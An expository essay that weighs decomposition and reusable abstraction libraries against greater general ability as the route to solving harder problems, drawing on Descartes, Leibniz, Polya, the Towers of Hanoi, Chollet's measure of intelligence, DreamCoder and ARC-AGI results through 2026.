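# Greater intelligence or structural decomposition: what solving harder problems requires

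## The question and the terms it is asked in

Problem solving is the search for a way to an aim that the solver cannot reach directly. In *Mathematical Discovery*, the mathematician George Polya (1981) described it as finding a way around an obstacle and thought it perhaps the most characteristic human activity. People who study mathematics, minds and machines disagree about what a solver needs to solve harder problems, and they give two main answers.

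On the first view, a problem is hard mostly because the solver has not yet recognised its structure. Problems from different fields share elements, and a solver who spots them can use decomposition, which means replacing a problem with smaller ones, called subproblems, whose answers combine to solve the whole. Many subproblems turn out to be ones the solver has met before. For these the solver can keep a library of abstractions, which are reusable patterns taken from several problems, or of programs, which are explicit procedures that a person or machine can follow to the answer without using judgement. As the library grows, the solver can solve harder problems without becoming more intelligent. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, defend a version of this view for large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots. They propose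 cutting big tasks into the smallest possible steps and handing out each step separately, rather than relying on continual improvement of the models.

On the second answer, this works for some problems, but not for those whose parts nobody has identified or that need an idea no library contains. Those problems require general ability, which is how well a solver does across many kinds of problem, including kinds for which nobody has prepared it. Someone also had to write the programs. The AI researcher François Chollet makes this point most sharply in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), where he argues that when an engineer works out a test puzzle and writes the solution down as a program, the only intelligence at work is the engineer's, and the program has none. He also thinks, however, that problems share a good deal of structure.

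The AI researcher Friedberg described this choice as early as 1958, in a passage Chollet quotes. For a machine to translate languages or solve mathematical problems with imagination, Friedberg thought, people must either reduce such activities to a science exact enough to spell out or develop a machine that can do them "without being told precisely how".

### Descartes's rule and Leibniz's complaint

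The dispute is much older than computers. In the *Discourse on the Method* of 1637, the French philosopher René Descartes set himself four rules for finding truth. The second was to divide every difficulty into as many parts as he could and, in the translation reprinted in MacTutor's *Descartes' Method*, as many as "might be necessary for its adequate solution". The third was to begin with the simplest things and move step by step to the complex. The French version of the second rule, which the quotation archive WIST reprints, ends slightly differently, with "pour les mieux résoudre" ("to solve them better"). Descartes therefore wanted parts that help solve the problem, but he gave no advice in the rule on how to recognise them.

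The philosopher and mathematician Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz complained about this some decades later. In Polya's translation, he wrote that the rule is "of little use as long as the art of dividing ... remains unexplained". He added that an inexperienced solver who picks unsuitable parts may increase the difficulty. In *On Wisdom*, a fragment cited in Couturat's *The Logic of Leibniz* (2016), he likewise complained that people who recommend dividing a problem overlook "some divisions that confuse more than they clarify".

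One of Polya's own puzzles illustrates the complaint. A captain's age, the number of his children and the length of his boat in feet are whole numbers whose product is 32,118. He has both sons and daughters, he has more years than children, and he is not yet a hundred. Polya splits this into two conditions. The first is that three whole numbers, none of them 1, multiply to 32,118. Since 32,118 = 2 × 3 × 53 × 101, only six triples qualify. The second is that there are at least four children, and that their number is less than the captain's age, which is under a hundred. Only one triple meets both conditions: 6 children, 53 years and 101 feet. A solver who started by listing the triples that meet the second condition would never finish, because it doesn't limit the boat's length. Polya reaches this split "after several trials", which he skips to save space, but the skill of dividing a problem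 lies in those trials.

Leibniz's remedy was more decomposition, not greater general ability. As Couturat describes it, the solver lists everything that distinguishes a thing from all others, then does the same for each item on the list, until only simple elements remain. These go into a "catalogue of simple thoughts", a library from which the solver can rebuild anything complex. Nobody ever finished the catalogue, and Polya ranks the quest for a universal method with the quest for the philosopher's stone. Couturat reads Leibniz as wanting to complete Descartes's method rather than replace it. Anfray (2019), in *Leibniz and Descartes*, gives a harsher account, in which Leibniz found the four rules both unnecessary and insufficient. Leibniz's complaint itself favors neither side, because either a better method or a better mind could supply the art of dividing.

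### Models, agents and verifiers

In the current form of the argument, the solver is often a machine. A language model is a neural network, a very large formula whose numbers developers adjust by training it on examples. It learns to continue text, and people can then ask it to solve a problem or choose an action. An agent is a language model run in a loop. It acts, for instance by sending a command to a computer, receives the result and acts again. In a multi-agent system, several agents each work on part of a task and pass messages to each other. All of this is software, but a language model is not a program in the sense above. Nobody can extract from it a procedure that is sure to give the right answer, and the same question asked twice may get two different replies.

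A verifier is anything that checks whether a proposed answer is correct. Programmers use test suites, and mathematicians increasingly use proof checkers. For the captain's boat problem, it is enough to do a multiplication and check the conditions. Checking an answer often takes far less work than finding one, so a solver with a good verifier can try many wrong answers before finding a right one.

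### Four sources of difficulty

"Harder" can mean at least four things, and the two views are not equally far apart on all of them.

The simplest way a problem can be harder is that it takes more steps. Suppose a solver gets each step right with probability p, its per-step success rate, and that errors are independent. The chance of getting s steps right in a row is then p^s. At p = 0.99 it falls to about one half after 69 steps, and at p = 0.999 after 693. Both camps accept this arithmetic. One wants to make the steps smaller and correct errors as they occur, while the other wants to raise p by building a better solver. Much of their disagreement is about cost.

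Search is a different difficulty, which arises when each step offers many options. In the standard psychological account, which goes back to Allen Newell and Herbert Simon and which Anderson (1993) summarises, a solver starts in one state and moves through others to try to reach one that satisfies the goal. In a maze the states are locations. With three options at each of twenty steps, there are 3^20 routes, about 3.5 billion. On the first view, the solver needs structure that rules out most of them, or a program fast enough to try them all. On the second, the solver needs to be good at recognising the promising ones. Polya gives a crossword clue that calls for some of each, "This form of rash aye is no proof" (seven letters). The letters of RASH AYE have 2,520 different orders. Polya calls writing them out boring and wasteful, though a computer can list them at once. Somebody still has to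 know what people say about proof to see that "hearsay" is the one that fits.

Coupling means that the parts of a problem constrain one another. Polya counts 21 conditions in a miniature crossword of six words. Twelve concern the clue or length of a single word, and the other nine each require two crossing words to share a letter. Six people could take one word each, but they would have to tell one another the shared letters. Those letters are the interface, the information that must pass between subproblems for their answers to fit together. Nine letters are easy to share. But when every part constrains every other, the interface may grow as large as the problem, and a solver who can consider the whole problem at once has an advantage that no better decomposition will remove. The first view therefore depends on such problems being rare, or at least less coupled than they look.

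The two views disagree most about novelty, when the solver lacks a needed idea. Young (2022), in *human problem solving*, a popular account of Newell and Simon's work, uses the nine-dot puzzle, which asks the solver to cross all nine dots of a square grid with four straight lines, without lifting the pencil. There are few lines to try, but people fail because they keep the lines inside the square, and the solution runs outside it. Young concludes that the hard part is sometimes choosing the right space to search. Searching the wrong space for longer doesn't help, and neither does dividing it up. A believer in decomposition has to answer that the missing idea was already in the library, perhaps under another name, or that the solver can assemble it from pieces that were. The other side holds that such cases call for a more able solver.

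### The Towers of Hanoi

One puzzle separates these sources unusually well, and for that reason it turns up throughout the literature. The French mathematician Édouard Lucas introduced it in 1883. It has three pegs and a stack of disks on the first peg, the largest at the bottom. The solver must bring the stack to the third peg, moving one disk at a time and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. A rule of three lines does this for any number n of disks:

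1. Move the top n − 1 disks to the spare peg, by this same rule.
2. Move the largest disk to the target peg.
3. Move the n − 1 disks from the spare peg to the target peg, by this same rule.

The rule is recursive, meaning that it calls itself for a smaller case, and it stops at zero disks because there is nothing to move. For three disks on pegs A, B and C, it produces seven moves: A to C, A to B, C to B, A to C, B to A, B to C, A to C.

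Lines 1 and 3 of the rule each take as many moves as a tower of n − 1 disks, and line 2 takes one move. The total number of moves is therefore T(n) = 2T(n − 1) + 1 with T(0) = 0, which gives T(n) = 2^n − 1. This is the minimum, because all the other disks must be on the spare peg before the largest disk can move, and they must all be moved back on top of it afterwards. Twenty disks need 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 moves, which would take about twelve days at one move a second.

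Following the rule takes very little ability, however many disks there are. The recursive version requires the solver to keep track of up to twenty unfinished goals, but an equivalent version doesn't. On odd-numbered moves, the solver moves the smallest disk one peg along, always in the same direction around the circle of pegs, which depends on whether n is odd or even. On even-numbered moves, the solver makes the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk in place. A patient child or a very short computer program could do this. Twenty disks have 3^20 legal arrangements, but a solver who follows the rule never has to search through them. The only remaining difficulty is the number of moves. If each move is correct with probability p = 0.999, the chance of completing all 1,048,575 moves without an error is less than 1 in 10^455. To have an even chance, the solver would have to err only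 about once in 1.5 million moves.

Discovering the rule takes a different ability from following it. The solver has to look beyond single moves and notice that a smaller copy of the same puzzle must be solved twice, once before the largest disk moves and once after. Psychologists call this strategy goal recursion, and people do not always discover it. The experiments in *The Effect of Mode of Presentation on Tower of Hanoi Problem Solving* suggest that circumstances affect whether they do, since solving one problem mentally first encouraged participants to use something close to goal recursion on a second. The same rule works for three disks and for sixty-four. Whether the bigger puzzle needs a more able solver therefore depends on whether the solver already has the rule, so an experimenter must decide whether to test the ability to discover the rule or the ability to follow it.

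Meyerson and colleagues, whose system made all 1,048,575 moves without an error, wrote the strategy into every instruction they gave the model so that they could separate the execution of clear instructions from insight into how to solve the task. They also took the definition of a step as given, and described how to discover good decompositions automatically as an open question, which is the same problem Leibniz complained about three centuries earlier.

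Hanoi makes decomposition look good in other ways too. Each part is the same puzzle with fewer disks, and a verifier can check any move instantly. The parts also need to exchange little information. In one set-up in *LEAD* (2026), a study of long chains of reasoning in language models, the model receives only the current position and returns one move and the next position. *LEAD* also uses a second puzzle, Checkers Jumping, in which two blocks of n pieces change places in (n + 1)² − 1 moves, or 440 moves for n = 20. By number of moves, twenty-disk Hanoi is more than two thousand times as hard, but that measure doesn't show which puzzle's solution rule is harder to find.

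### Three senses of "intelligence"

The word "intelligence" in the question is also ambiguous. Early in the twentieth century the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even seemingly unrelated ones, and he proposed a single general factor, g, to explain the correlations. Gurevich (2024), in *On a measure of intelligence*, quotes the psychologist Richard Haier, who calls it the most replicated finding in psychology, though Gurevich doubts that one number can sum up intelligence. The factor describes how people differ on tests of things people can do. Chollet compares it to physical fitness. Fit people tend to do better at running, swimming and sit-ups alike, but none of them could survive on the surface of Venus. In this sense, the question is whether people with more g solve harder problems, and how far a good method or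 a group of colleagues can make up the difference. That question has no obvious application to a machine.

Chollet's own definition is meant for machines as well. He defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency", or how efficiently a system picks up new skills across some range of tasks, given its priors, its experience and the generalization difficulty of the tasks. Priors are what the system knows at the start, experience is its practice, and generalization difficulty is roughly how far the test departs from the practice. If two systems begin with similar knowledge and get similar practice on tasks not known in advance, the one that ends up with more skill is more intelligent. Chollet controls for knowledge and practice because an unlimited amount of either can produce skill at almost anything. His example is a lookup table that responds to each new situation with the response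 stored for the most similar old one. Given enough samples, it would master any video game but be useless at everything else.

The formal version has more problems. Chollet measures generalization difficulty by the ratio H(S | T) / H(S), where S is the shortest solution that reaches the required skill on the test and T is the shortest solution that is optimal on the practice material. H(S) is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs S, and H(S | T) is that length when the program may use T as input. A ratio near 0 means that T supplies almost all the information needed to produce S. Gurevich points out that these lengths depend on the choice of programming language. A language that adds a million to both would change a ratio of 1/100 to 1,000,001/1,000,100, which is nearly 1. There is also no general procedure for computing the lengths. Gurevich does not think this ruins the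 idea, since little of it depends on the formalism, but he doubts that everything people mean by intelligence reduces to it. The computer scientist Leslie Valiant, whom he consulted, asked what real-world phenomenon the model corresponds to.

Under this definition, a library of programs counts as prior knowledge, so adding programs makes a solver more skilled but no more intelligent. The question then becomes how far a given problem is from anything the solver already has. For the problem with twenty disks, that distance is zero if the solver already has the rule.

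In the third sense, common in talk about AI products, a model's intelligence is its combined score on a collection of benchmarks, or standard tests. Chollet objects that developers know the tasks in advance and can prepare for them, so the total measures skills, however many tasks are included. Meyerson and colleagues use a still rougher proxy for intelligence, the price of a model's output. From here on, "intelligence" means general ability unless another sense is named. Like a benchmark score, general ability concerns what a solver can do, but it also covers problems for which nobody trained the solver. A benchmark total does not separate general ability from trained skill. A model may gain points because it copes better with unfamiliar problems or because training has given it more patterns to reuse, and a believer in libraries would predict the second kind of gain. The scores do allow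 a practical test of whether a lower-scoring model, given a good decomposition, can keep up with a higher-scoring one that works alone.

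## The argument from structure shared between problems

The case for solving harder problems with decomposition and libraries rests on four claims:

1. Problems that look different consist mostly of the same small stock of elements.
2. A solver can extract these elements from experience.
3. Someone can write the elements down as programs.
4. A solver who recombines the programs can solve new problems without becoming more able.

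The conclusion depends on all three premises. If problems rarely shared elements, few elements would be worth collecting. If nobody could write those elements as programs, using them would still take judgement. And if recombining them took as much ability as solving a problem from scratch, a library of them would save nothing.

### The kaleidoscope hypothesis

The best-known statement of the claim that elements recur is in Chollet's textbook *Deep Learning with Python*. Chollet proposes that a fairly small number of "atoms of meaning" make up everything people meet in the world. He calls this the kaleidoscope hypothesis, because a kaleidoscope makes endless patterns out of a few glass beads and some mirrors. Most of his evidence is analogies. Someone from the seventeenth century might describe a jet as a loud metal bird, and teachers explain electricity as water in a pipe. Other resemblances,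 such as the one between electromagnetism and gravity, exist whether or not anyone notices them.

He also has an argument that doesn't depend on examples. If a situation had nothing in common with anything the solver had met before, no amount of intelligence would help. People do cope with new situations, so these must share something with old ones. This is a good reason to think some structure recurs, but a weaker reason to think that the stock of such structures is small or that it contains what an unsolved problem needs. The problems people have coped with are a biased sample, because they are the ones for which familiar ideas were enough. An analogy can also be correct and still not help much. For example, calling an airplane a "metal bird" helps explain its wings but not its engine.

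In *The Missing Foundations of Intelligence*, Tomaso Poggio and John Gabrieli (2026) propose a mathematical relative of the hypothesis, called sparse compositionality. It holds that any function a computer can work out efficiently must break down into layers of simple functions, each with only a few inputs. Suppose the answer to a question depends on 100 yes-or-no facts. A complete table of answers would have 2^100 rows, or about 1.3 × 10^30. But if small functions can combine the facts in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on as in a knockout tournament, 99 of these functions produce the answer. Each needs a table of four rows, for a total of 396, which is manageable for a learner who knows the structure of the pairings.

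This supports the idea of a library less than it may seem to. Engineers can build any digital circuit from copies of one element, the NAND gate, which outputs 0 only when both its inputs are 1, but knowing that element doesn't help anyone solve a problem. A useful library needs elements large enough to save work and common enough to recur, and sparse compositionality doesn't guarantee that different problems share such elements. It also doesn't explain how a learner would find them. For that, Poggio and Gabrieli rely on a second principle, genericity, which holds roughly that the functions people care about contain simple, stable signals that guide a learner towards a solution. They describe it as the more conjectural of their two principles.

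Whether an element can be written as a program depends on what kind of element it is. Chollet's *Deep Learning with Python* distinguishes abstraction based on resemblance from abstraction based on exact structure. A person who has seen many beetles can place a new one by its resemblance to a few typical beetles. A programmer who notices that two functions have exactly the same structure can write a single function to replace both. Exact structure is easy to program. A sorting routine takes a few lines and works on lists of any length, whereas a neural network trained to sort five numbers needs a great many examples and still makes mistakes. Resemblance is harder to program. Chollet estimates that a hand-written program for reading handwritten digits would run to thousands of lines and might reach 90% accuracy, and that a trained network would do better with less trouble. He thinks almost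 all thought mixes the two kinds of abstraction. Even a mathematician writing a proof starts with a hunch about where it is going. If so, only part of the stock of elements can be written as programs.

### What a library saves

Program synthesis is the automatic search for a program that does a given job. The user supplies some primitives, which are the basic operations of a small programming language, and a few examples of inputs with their correct outputs. The software combines the primitives into candidate programs and runs each one on the examples, which act as the verifier. A couple of examples may be enough, far fewer than a neural network needs, but the number of candidates grows rapidly as programs get longer.

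Suppose there are ten primitives and the shortest program that works has twelve steps. There are 10^12 programs of that length, and a computer that tests a million a second would take about eleven and a half days to test them all. Now suppose that solving earlier problems has produced ten abstractions, each a useful, named sequence of primitives, and that the same program can be written with them in four calls. Each call can be any of the ten primitives or ten abstractions, so there are 20^4 = 160,000 candidates. The same computer, using the same search method, can test them all in less than a fifth of a second.

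The library stops saving time if the new problem doesn't resemble the old ones. When none of the ten abstractions helps, the software still has to find twelve steps but now picks each from twenty items instead of ten, so the search becomes 2^12 = 4,096 times as long. With these figures, the library shortens the search only if it reduces the program to nine calls or fewer.

A large library is also hard to search. With a thousand abstractions and ten primitives, there are 1,010^4 programs of just four calls, slightly more than the trillion candidates in the original search. A solver with a large library therefore needs a way to tell which few items are likely to matter. Knoop and Chollet (2024), in *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis*, want a neural network to do this. They compare it to chess, where a player calculates only a handful of moves and picks them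 by intuition. Players gain that intuition from experience, but it is also the kind of thing people mean when they call one player more able than another.

### How software builds its own library

The classic case of library learning is DreamCoder, which Kevin Ellis and colleagues published in 2021. In each cycle, it first searches for programs that solve a set of training problems, while a neural network suggests which library functions to try. Next it looks through those programs for fragments worth naming and adds them to the library. Then it retrains the network, partly on problems it has solved and partly on problems it has created by running random programs built from the new library. When the next cycle starts, some problems that were out of reach have short solutions that use the new functions.

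DreamCoder chooses the fragments by compression, adding an abstraction if it reduces the combined length of the library and all the solutions. A simplified count shows why this picks out shared structure. Suppose three solutions of twelve steps each contain the same five-step sequence. Defining the sequence once takes five steps, but each solution then needs only one step in place of those five and shrinks to eight. The total falls from 36 steps to 5 + 24 = 29. If only one solution contained the sequence, the total would rise by one step. In general, naming a fragment of L steps that occurs in u places saves u(L − 1) − L steps.

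However, solutions seldom repeat each other exactly. One program might double every number in a list, and another might subtract one from each. DreamCoder therefore rewrites programs in equivalent forms until a common structure appears. Here the structure is "apply some operation to every item", which programmers call "map". DreamCoder can find map this way, starting from more basic operations. In Ellis and colleagues' experiments, it eventually sorted lists with a learned routine that called other learned routines, several layers deep. The same program written in the original primitives would have been much too long for the search to find. People still supplied the primitives, training problems and compression method, and the domains were small, such as lists, simple drawings and towers of blocks.

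More recent systems often have a language model write the candidate programs, which avoids much of the blind search. In 2025 Eric Pang built one for the ARC-AGI puzzles, following DreamCoder's design. It saved promising programs in a library that the model could use on later puzzles. Another 2025 system, which won second place in ARC Prize's paper awards, has no separate library. It retrains its language model on the results of its own searches, so that the model absorbs whatever the programs have in common. AlexNot, a 2026 system, uses no neural network. Case and Danger describe it in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* as an evolutionary search for the programs that best compress the data. The system that retrains its model complicates the argument about ability, because once the shared structure is in the model, it is hard to tell whether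 the solver has acquired more abstractions or become more able.

### Recombining the parts

Small experiments are a good test of whether learned parts are easy to recombine, because the experimenters control which parts a solver has learned. In *Limits of Transformer Language Models on Learning to Compose Algorithms* (2024), Thomm, Camposampiero and colleagues trained language models from scratch on four tasks and on the parts of those tasks. In one task, the model reads a row of words and starts from a given one. It repeatedly jumps to the word whose first two characters match the last two of the current word, and at each stop it must write down the word to its right. The parts included copying a row, copying it backwards and following the chain of jumps.

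Thomm and colleagues measured how many examples of the whole task a model needs when it learns the parts in the same training run. A model that reused the parts well should need fewer examples than the hardest part requires, or at least fewer than all the parts together. On all four tasks, the model needed more than all the parts together. The jumping task took about a million examples, roughly ten times as many as its parts combined, and also training on the parts gave no significant benefit. Thomm and colleagues suspect that the model learned the whole task from scratch each time.

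A far simpler solver, with only 121 adjustable settings, learned the same task from a single example, but it was given the parts as ready-made primitives. Recombining the parts was therefore easy for a solver that could call each one as a separate program, and very hard for a network that had learned the same parts without keeping them separate.

The team also gave the jumping task to commercial models. With worked examples and step-by-step instructions, but no tools for running code, GPT-4 and Gemini-Pro solved none of the problems. OpenAI's o1-preview reached 70% when the instructions described the procedure, although it could not infer the task from examples alone. All three models are now old, but the difference between them still matters because it came from a better model rather than a better decomposition of the task.

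Ootani (2026), in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, compared a single network with a pipeline of specialist networks trained on the same total number of examples. The networks were tiny, with 11,856 adjustable numbers each. The task was to take four digits and give the last digit of a × b + c × d. The single network trained on 160 of the 10,000 possible problems. In the pipeline, one network trained on 80 multiplications and another on 80 additions. Ootani counted a run as a success if it reached 70% accuracy on problems outside the training data, and ran each arrangement ten times from different random starting points. At the better of two training settings, the pipeline succeeded all ten times, with a mean accuracy of 89%, while the single network never succeeded and averaged 21%. At the other setting, the pipeline succeeded four times out of ten, and the single network again never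 succeeded.

Ootani added a third arm to test whether the specialists did better because they saw intermediate results that the single network had to guess. In this arm, a single network trained on 160 whole problems but learned to write out both products and then their sum. It also failed all ten times, with a mean accuracy of 31%. Ootani attributes the difference to coverage, because 160 examples cover 1.6% of the possible whole problems, while 80 examples cover 80% of the hundred possible multiplications.

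That can't be the whole explanation. If the 160 whole problems were a random sample, a × b alone should have covered about 80 of the hundred possible multiplications, so the third network saw about as many as the specialist did. But it also had to learn that c and d don't affect a × b. The pipeline didn't have to learn this, because Ootani had already divided the problem in the right place.

The specialist networks generalised poorly. In one run, the addition network scored 97% on sums it had seen in training and 10% on the rest, so it had mostly memorised the training sums. But two memorised tables of a hundred entries each are enough to solve 10,000 problems, almost all of them new to the pipeline. This is an unusually clear example of solving new problems without a more able solver. The task is a toy one, though, and the single network learned it almost perfectly with more data (4,000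 of the 10,000 problems).

### Three versions of ARC-AGI

The largest body of evidence comes from ARC-AGI, which Chollet introduced in 2019 as a test of adaptation to novelty. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. A hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, for instance by removing everything except the largest shape, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, but the rules all draw on a few basic notions, such as counting and simple geometry. The puzzles are thus designed to be new combinations of old elements. Success on them can show that a solver recombines such elements well, but not that problems elsewhere consist of shared elements.

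The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet set up with the entrepreneur Mike Knoop, runs a yearly competition on the puzzles. In March 2025 it released ARC-AGI-2, which has the same format but needs longer chains of reasoning. People took five minutes per puzzle on average. ARC-AGI-3 followed in March 2026 and consists of small games without instructions, in which the solver has to discover both the rules and the aim. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that the score depends on how many actions a system takes compared with a good first-time human player. The ratio is squared, so trial and error lowers the score sharply. A system that takes 100 actions where the person took 10 gets 1% for that level.

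The first two versions of ARC-AGI now leave little room for improvement. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored above 90% on both, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 did too, at a cost per puzzle that Alberto calls negligible in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*. In the 2026 competition, whose results came out on 4 December, four teams passed the organisers' 85% mark for the main prize on ARC-AGI-2. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen's team, Fields Model, came first with 91.25%. Its system ran on open-source AI without internet access, according to the winners' press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026). ARC-AGI-3 still separates the leading models when they all use the same set-up. Scores on it rose within months from under 1% to 62.7%, as reported in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's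 GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and then to 81.2%.

The table gives some of the main results. The scores come from different sets of puzzles, some public and some hidden, so small differences mean little.

| Test | System | Method | Score | Cost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | Competition winner, 2020 | Search over programs | 19% | – | Knoop and Chollet |
| ARC-AGI-1 | GPT-4o, 2024 | Model writes 2,048 programs per puzzle | 43% | – | Knoop and Chollet |
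| ARC-AGI-1 | OpenAI o3, 2024 | Model reasons at length | 76%, then 88% with more computing | About $200, then over $20,000 per puzzle | *Deep Learning with Python* |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Claude Opus 5, 2026 | Model reasons at length | 97.5% | – | The Decoder |
| ARC-AGI-2 | AlexNot, 2026 | Search over programs, no neural network | 13.33% | $0.000035 per puzzle | Case and Danger |
| ARC-AGI-2 | NVARC, 2025 | Neural network | 24.0% | $0.20 per puzzle | ARC Prize |
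| ARC-AGI-2 | Claude Opus 5, 2026 | Model reasons at length | 90.4% | – | The Decoder |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Fields Model, 2026 | Open-source AI, offline | 91.25% | – | Faisal |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Leading models, March 2026 | Standard set-up | Under 1% | – | The Decoder |
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Standard set-up | 62.7% | $26,000 for the test | ARC Prize |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Claude Fable 5.2, December 2026 | Standard set-up | 81.2% | – | Faisal |

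### Search over programs or stronger models

Program search led early on, when the first competition's winner scored 19% and GPT-3 scored 0%. By 2024, refined versions of the same brute-force method had reached 36%. Making language models bigger barely helped. *Deep Learning with Python* estimates that they grew about 50,000-fold from GPT-2 to GPT-4.5 and gained around ten percentage points on ARC-AGI-1. Program search is also very cheap. AlexNot scored 13.33% on ARC-AGI-2, which is low by the standards of 2026, but it cost less than a hundredth of a cent per puzzle. Case and Danger combined program search with NVARC, the neural network that had won the year before, and reached 31.53%, more than either had scored alone.

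But pure search runs into the explosion of candidates, even when a language model writes the programs. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt got the 43% in the table by having GPT-4o write 2,048 programs for each puzzle and running them on the examples. He found that accuracy rose with the logarithm of the number of programs, so each equal gain required multiplying that number by the same factor. Knoop and Chollet estimated that beating the test this way would take more than 100 million programs per puzzle, nearly fifty thousand times as many as Greenblatt used.

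The scores above 90% came later, from models that reason at length before they answer. Those scores don't clearly favor the stronger solver, because reasoning at length is itself partly a search. *Deep Learning with Python* treats a search through reasoning steps in ordinary language as a close relative of a search through programs, and notes that every top entry in the 2024 competition either searched or retrained itself during the test. ARC Prize (2025) named "refinement loops", in which systems keep improving their own attempts, as the main development of the following year. It is probably the case that search was necessary throughout and that the big gains came when better models learned where to search. Chollet had predicted something similar, a program search guided by a neural network. But he also wrote that language models could not recombine what they know into new programs, which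 is hard to reconcile with their scores since then.

ARC-AGI-3 shows more clearly how much the software around a model contributes. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes running GPT-5.6 Sol with two changes. The model kept its earlier reasoning from one move to the next, and the software summarised old material instead of cutting it off. With these settings, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first. Its overall score rose from 7.8% to 38.3%. Later, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in the standard set-up and 100% with an adapter that let it carry its reasoning forward. So the same model can gain about 30 points without becoming more able in any ordinary sense, though these gains came from better memory rather than a library of shared elements.

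When people did supply the structure, it didn't carry over to a new game. Opus 4.6, an earlier Claude model, scored 97.1% on a game for which researchers had hand-built supporting software and 0% on an unfamiliar game, as The Decoder reported. This is only one pair of games, and a more general set of tools might have done better. Still, the 0% score counts against the idea that ready-made parts can replace ability. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet makes a similar distinction, accepting general-purpose settings that are open to every user but ruling out software that contains knowledge of the test.

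A small specialised network reached a similar limit. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a model with 75 million adjustable numbers, designed around the two-dimensional layout of the grids. It trained and answered in a little over four hours on a single chip. On ARC-AGI-1 it matched the 76% of o3's cheaper run, but on ARC-AGI-2 it reached only about 17%, or 22% when eight such models worked together. Building in the structure of the puzzles produced a high score with little computation on the easier set, but helped much less on the harder one.

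It is also unclear how much of the "stronger" models' advantage comes from general ability. Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 when the previous record was 7.8%. ARC Prize attributed this to better reasoning, noting that the model had translated puzzles into algebra and written its own equations for reflections. The Decoder raises the possibility that Anthropic, which developed Opus 5 after the test's format was public, may have trained it on similar games. On a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8. It stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before its first move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. That pattern would fit a model that had learned more game elements without getting better at combining them. It doesn't explain away the rise to 81.2% since then, but it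 does mean that a new model's higher score is not automatically evidence of general ability.

### Mining as intelligence

In *Deep Learning with Python*, Chollet treats mining abstractions and recombining them as intelligence itself, and counts a solver as more intelligent the more efficiently it does both. He does not conclude from the kaleidoscope hypothesis that solvers can do without more intelligence. Knoop and Chollet compare a collection of skills to a road network, and intelligence to a company that can build new roads. On this reading, the hypothesis explains why intelligence works at all. It is also compatible with the view that harder problems need a more able solver, because even if the world consists of a few recurring elements, it may take a very able solver to identify them.

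The best reply is that somebody has to extract each abstraction only once. Chollet imagines a global library to which all AI systems contribute, so that no problem needs solving twice. Extracting abstractions would still take intelligence, but any given problem would require less of it as the library grew. DreamCoder shows on a small scale that even the extraction need not take great intelligence. Its search and compression procedures stayed the same from the first cycle to the last, while its experience grew. Under Chollet's definition of intelligence, which discounts experience, DreamCoder became more skilled but not more intelligent.

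But people had chosen DreamCoder's problems from domains where the primitives were known to be adequate. The organisers of ARC-AGI evidently doubt that recombination is enough everywhere. Faisal reports that they plan to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027, with tasks that require the solver to come up with new ideas as well as apply known ones.

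## The argument for greater general ability

While the case for libraries starts from the parts that problems share, the case for general ability starts from the claim that a solver who does well on one kind of problem tends to do well on others, even when the problems have little visible in common. Proponents also claim that something in the solver produces this pattern, and that a solver with too little of it can't solve the hardest problems, however cleverly the work is arranged. If they are right, better decompositions eventually stop helping, and solving harder problems requires a more able solver.

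Almost nobody disputes the pattern, but its cause is much less clear, both in people and in machines. Test scores are also weak evidence about the hardest problems, because test takers normally work alone and nobody checks what low scorers could do if their work were better organised.

### Why people's test scores go together

Psychologists call the correlations Spearman noticed between mental tests the positive manifold. To measure its strength, they find the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variation between people. According to Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, this sum typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance. The rest comes from narrower abilities and measurement error. The choice of tests seems to matter little, since general factors from independently designed sets of tests correlate above 0.95.

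The pattern also appears outside rich Western countries. For *Spearman's g found in 31 non-Western nations*, the psychologist Russell Warne and his student Burningham collected data from places where they thought a general factor was least likely to appear. They found one in 94 of 97 data sets, according to UVU, Warne's university in Utah. Genetic influences on test scores are also partly general and partly specific. In *The Genetic Specificity of Cognitive Tests After Controlling for General Cognitive Ability*, a shared genetic factor accounts for an average of 46.8% of the genetic variance in twelve tests. It accounts for far more of the variance in verbal and numerical reasoning than in reaction time.

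None of this identifies a cause. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017) compares two ways of reading a general factor. It could be like temperature, which is real and makes a set of mediocre thermometers roughly agree. Or it could be like an economic index, which summarizes many numbers but doesn't cause any of them. Psychologists have argued for more than a century over which g resembles.

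In 1916, Godfrey Thomson offered a rival to Spearman's explanation, and correlations between test scores cannot show which is right. Suppose the mind has 1,000 small, unrelated processes, and each test draws on a random 490 of them, all equally important. Any two tests will share about 240 processes, so their scores will correlate at about 240/490, or 0.49. If instead one general ability contributes to every test and correlates at 0.7 with each score, any two tests will correlate at 0.7 × 0.7, which is also 0.49. With ten tests, the general factor accounts for about 54% of the variance in both cases, although only the second case includes a general ability.

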